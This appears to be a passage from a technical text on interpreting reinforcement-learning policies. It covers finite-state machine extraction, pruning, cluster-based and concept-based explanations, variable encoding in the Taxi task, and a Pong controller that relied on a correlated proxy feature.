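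Many controllers with memory use a *recurrent network*, which passes a list of numbers from each decision to the next. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts such a network into a *Moore machine*, which has a finite set of memory states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each pair of memory state and observation. The three-move policy for the corridor is a Moore machine with memory states labelled right, left and right, where each leads to the next whatever the agent sees.

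The conversion works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and its internal description of each observation.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memories and one for the observations, to compress each list of numbers into a short code and rebuild the list from it. Every entry in the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert these two networks into the original, so that all memories and observations pass through the codes. If performance falls, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
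4. Run the result, treat each distinct code as one memory state or one observation, and record the transitions in a table.
5. Merge memory states that lead to the same behaviour, and observations that have the same effects.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine. One task required only the current observation, another required only counting steps, and a third required both. They tested four code sizes on each task and recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of the 12 cases.

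One machine for the video game Pong shrank from 373 memory states and 372 observations to 3 memory states and 10 observations, and still scored a perfect 21. Each observation led to the same memory state whatever the current state was, so the policy didn't need its memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one observation, so their actions didn't depend on the screen. The Freeway policy always went up. The Bowling policy played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop, which isn't obvious to someone watching the game.

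The codes can also lose information about rare but important situations. In Breakout, the original network scored 773, but the best machine scored 423. After clearing the first board, a player must press the fire button to continue, and the machine never pressed it. This situation is so rare that the compressing networks had not learned to reproduce it.

### Small machines that hide their reasons

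A machine with only three memory states may still be hard to understand. Merging states preserves the machine's behaviour, but one merged state can cover scenes that a person would call completely different. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) therefore start from the large, unmerged machine. They replace each unbranched sequence of memory states with a single arrow, which leaves only the *decision points*, where the next memory state depends on the observation.

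In one Pong machine, this left a single decision point, which the policy reached once per round before entering one of three loops. The observations on two of the branches were almost identical, differing because the ball starts in a slightly different position in odd and even rounds. To test whether the choice mattered, the researchers removed branches one at a time and made the machine take the most common remaining branch. With one branch left, the machine used no input from the screen and still scored 21.

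In all seven Atari games tested, the policy could be replaced by a fixed sequence of actions with no loss in score. This was possible because the games had no randomness, but the networks had not simply learned fixed sequences. In six of the games, the machines reacted to the screen in unnecessary ways. Rules describing those reactions could be perfectly faithful to the policy and still give a false impression of strategy.

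The pruned machine is a different policy, though. If the original network is still the one in use, it still reacts to the ball's starting position, and a faithful description has to include that reaction. Pruning instead tests whether the policy needs an observation to score well.

The method worked less well when there was more randomness. Pruning reduced the machine for balancing a pole from six decision points to two, which the researchers could interpret as moving left or right according to the pole's motion, but it left 184 of the 195 decision points in the machine for a lunar lander. In versions of the Atari games with randomness, different runs mostly passed through different memory states, so the machines were too large to analyse easily. A real junction has random arrivals, so it would probably be closer to these harder cases.

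### Variables without a meaning

Koul and colleagues left interpreting their observation codes for future work. A rule such as "in observation 7, move up" may be exact, but nobody can compare it with what happens on the screen. Pixels and learned features, such as the 16 numbers in *ReShap*, cause the same difficulty.

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, shows how much we can find out about a variable without learning what it means. A network plays Go on a 7-by-7 board, and a program sorts the network's internal descriptions of positions into 64 clusters. A new policy then chooses its move from the cluster number alone. Assigning a position to a different cluster changed the move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials, so the clusters affect the policy's choice of move.

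Replacing the policy's choices with random moves in cluster 16, which contained 15.4 per cent of positions, lowered the policy's win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent. Doing the same in cluster 47, which contained 33 per cent of positions, lowered it only to 90.6 per cent. An engineer would know from this that cluster 16 deserves attention, but not whether it represents an attack, a defence or a particular stage of the game.

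The numbering is also unstable. Repeating the clustering with other random seeds gave an agreement of 0.214, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pravetz argues that the underlying structure is largely the same, citing a second measure that gave 0.587 but doesn't correct for chance agreement. In either case, a rule about cluster 16 applies only to one run of the program.

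A high win rate also doesn't show that the clusters capture strategy. Another agent put every position it met into a single cluster, so it effectively followed one fixed plan, and it won 98 per cent of its games against the same opponent. On Breakout, the original network earned 15.1 points per life, while the cluster policy earned 0.3, no better than random play. Pravetz attributes this failure to the clusters grouping similar-looking frames in which the ball is moving in different directions. The network had information about the ball's motion, but the cluster numbers did not preserve it.

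### Giving learned variables a name

Some researchers attach meanings to learned variables after training. In one *Neural DNF-MT* task, the agent has to open three doors along a corridor. Part of the network learns its own true-or-false predicates, so the rules contain conditions such as "a_5 and a_8". Baugh and colleagues then search for the smallest set of raw observations that defines each predicate. More than one definition may fit, so the result is only a possible meaning.

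*Escaping Local Views* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of agents in a combat game, where each agent sees only part of the battlefield. The method learns concepts without labels, then measures which part of the observation each concept helps most to reconstruct. In one model, this linked the concepts to movement, individual enemies, teammates, the agent's own condition, unit types and past actions. Changing the concepts during play affected the policy, though some had much larger effects than others. But a label such as "enemy" only identifies the part of the observation that a concept is most closely tied to, not whether a high value means that the enemy is near, weak or about to attack.

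The alternative is to start with named predicates and let a program choose among them. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) call a concept relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. They measure the harm of confusing two states by the largest difference between the states' Q-values for the same action. Suppose the Q-values for the actions NS and EW are −12 and −20 in one state and −30 and −18 in another. The differences are 18 and 2, so the harm is 18. The program picks a limited number of predicates to minimize the total harm from all confused pairs, while separating most pairs that need different actions.

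The loss in expected return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest cost of any confused pair. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this bound is 20,000, so it is of little practical use. In the experiments, when the program could keep a quarter of the candidate predicates and the agent could evaluate them perfectly, the resulting policies beat those from three simpler selection methods on four of five tasks, the exception being Pong.

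These policies learn from the chosen predicates directly, but an engineer could use the same test to choose a vocabulary for extracted rules. The test can only select from the candidates it receives, so if every candidate is a presence bit, the vocabulary will not include the length of the queue.

### The same information in different groups

A description can also contain every fact and still group the facts badly. The standard version of the Taxi task combines its four variables into one number:

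state = ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

The combined number loses no information, because all four variables can be recovered from it. But moving the taxi down one row adds 100 to the number, while changing the destination may add only 1. Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that trained their rule-based network directly on this task, so they trained it to imitate an ordinary network. They suspect that the combined number makes short rules hard to learn.

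The grouping also affects which counterfactuals Elashkin and Grumberg's search finds. For example, a taxi in row 0 and column 0, next to its passenger, with destination 2, has state number 2. With four separate variables, moving the taxi down one row is a single step that changes the action from picking up to driving, so it is one of the nearest counterfactuals.

If the search instead treats the state number as one numerical variable, that change is 100 steps away. The neighbours of state 2 are states 1 and 3, which differ from it only in the destination. State 4, in which the passenger is somewhere else, is two steps away. The explanation would then mention the passenger but not the taxi's position, which matters just as much.

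Sufficient reasons also change with the choice of variables. With separate variables, the reason for picking up is that the taxi and the passenger are in the same place, whatever the destination. With a single variable, the only available reason is "the state number is 2", which explains nothing. An engineer should therefore choose variables that can change separately in the real world, and check whether an important explanation still holds when the variables are grouped in another reasonable way.

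### One variable standing in for another

A rule with clear names and sensible groups can still be misread. Delfosse and colleagues extracted a decision tree from their Pong controller and found that the controller compared the height of its own paddle with that of the enemy's paddle and largely ignored the ball, which a player should watch. This worked because the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between their heights was above 99 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the enemy's paddle a more reliable guide.

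The researchers then made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing. The controller's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary deep networks that had learned from the screen. Those networks had seemed to be using the right information, because maps of the image regions that influenced them highlighted the ball and both paddles. The tree was more useful here because it showed which two things the controller compared.

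After the researchers removed the enemy from the controller's input and retrained the controller, it could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible enemy. Changing only the features used in the rules would not have worked. A tree without the enemy's position could have used the ball's height instead and matched the network in nearly every recorded state, which would have hidden the fault.

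A tree may also test a variable that the network doesn't use. If two variables are almost always equal, a tree learner may pick either of them, so a tree that tests the enemy's paddle doesn't prove that the network uses it. Neither high fidelity on ordinary records nor a method that selects predicates from ordinary play can show whether it does. The test with the invisible enemy was informative because it separated the paddle from the ball.

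A signal engineer can do the same with detectors. If the north and south approaches always fill up together in the recorded rush hours, an extracted rule may test the south detector even though the network responds to the north one. The engineer can test the network on states in which only one detector is occupied. If the network relies on the wrong detector, it needs retraining on traffic in which the two approaches fill up separately.
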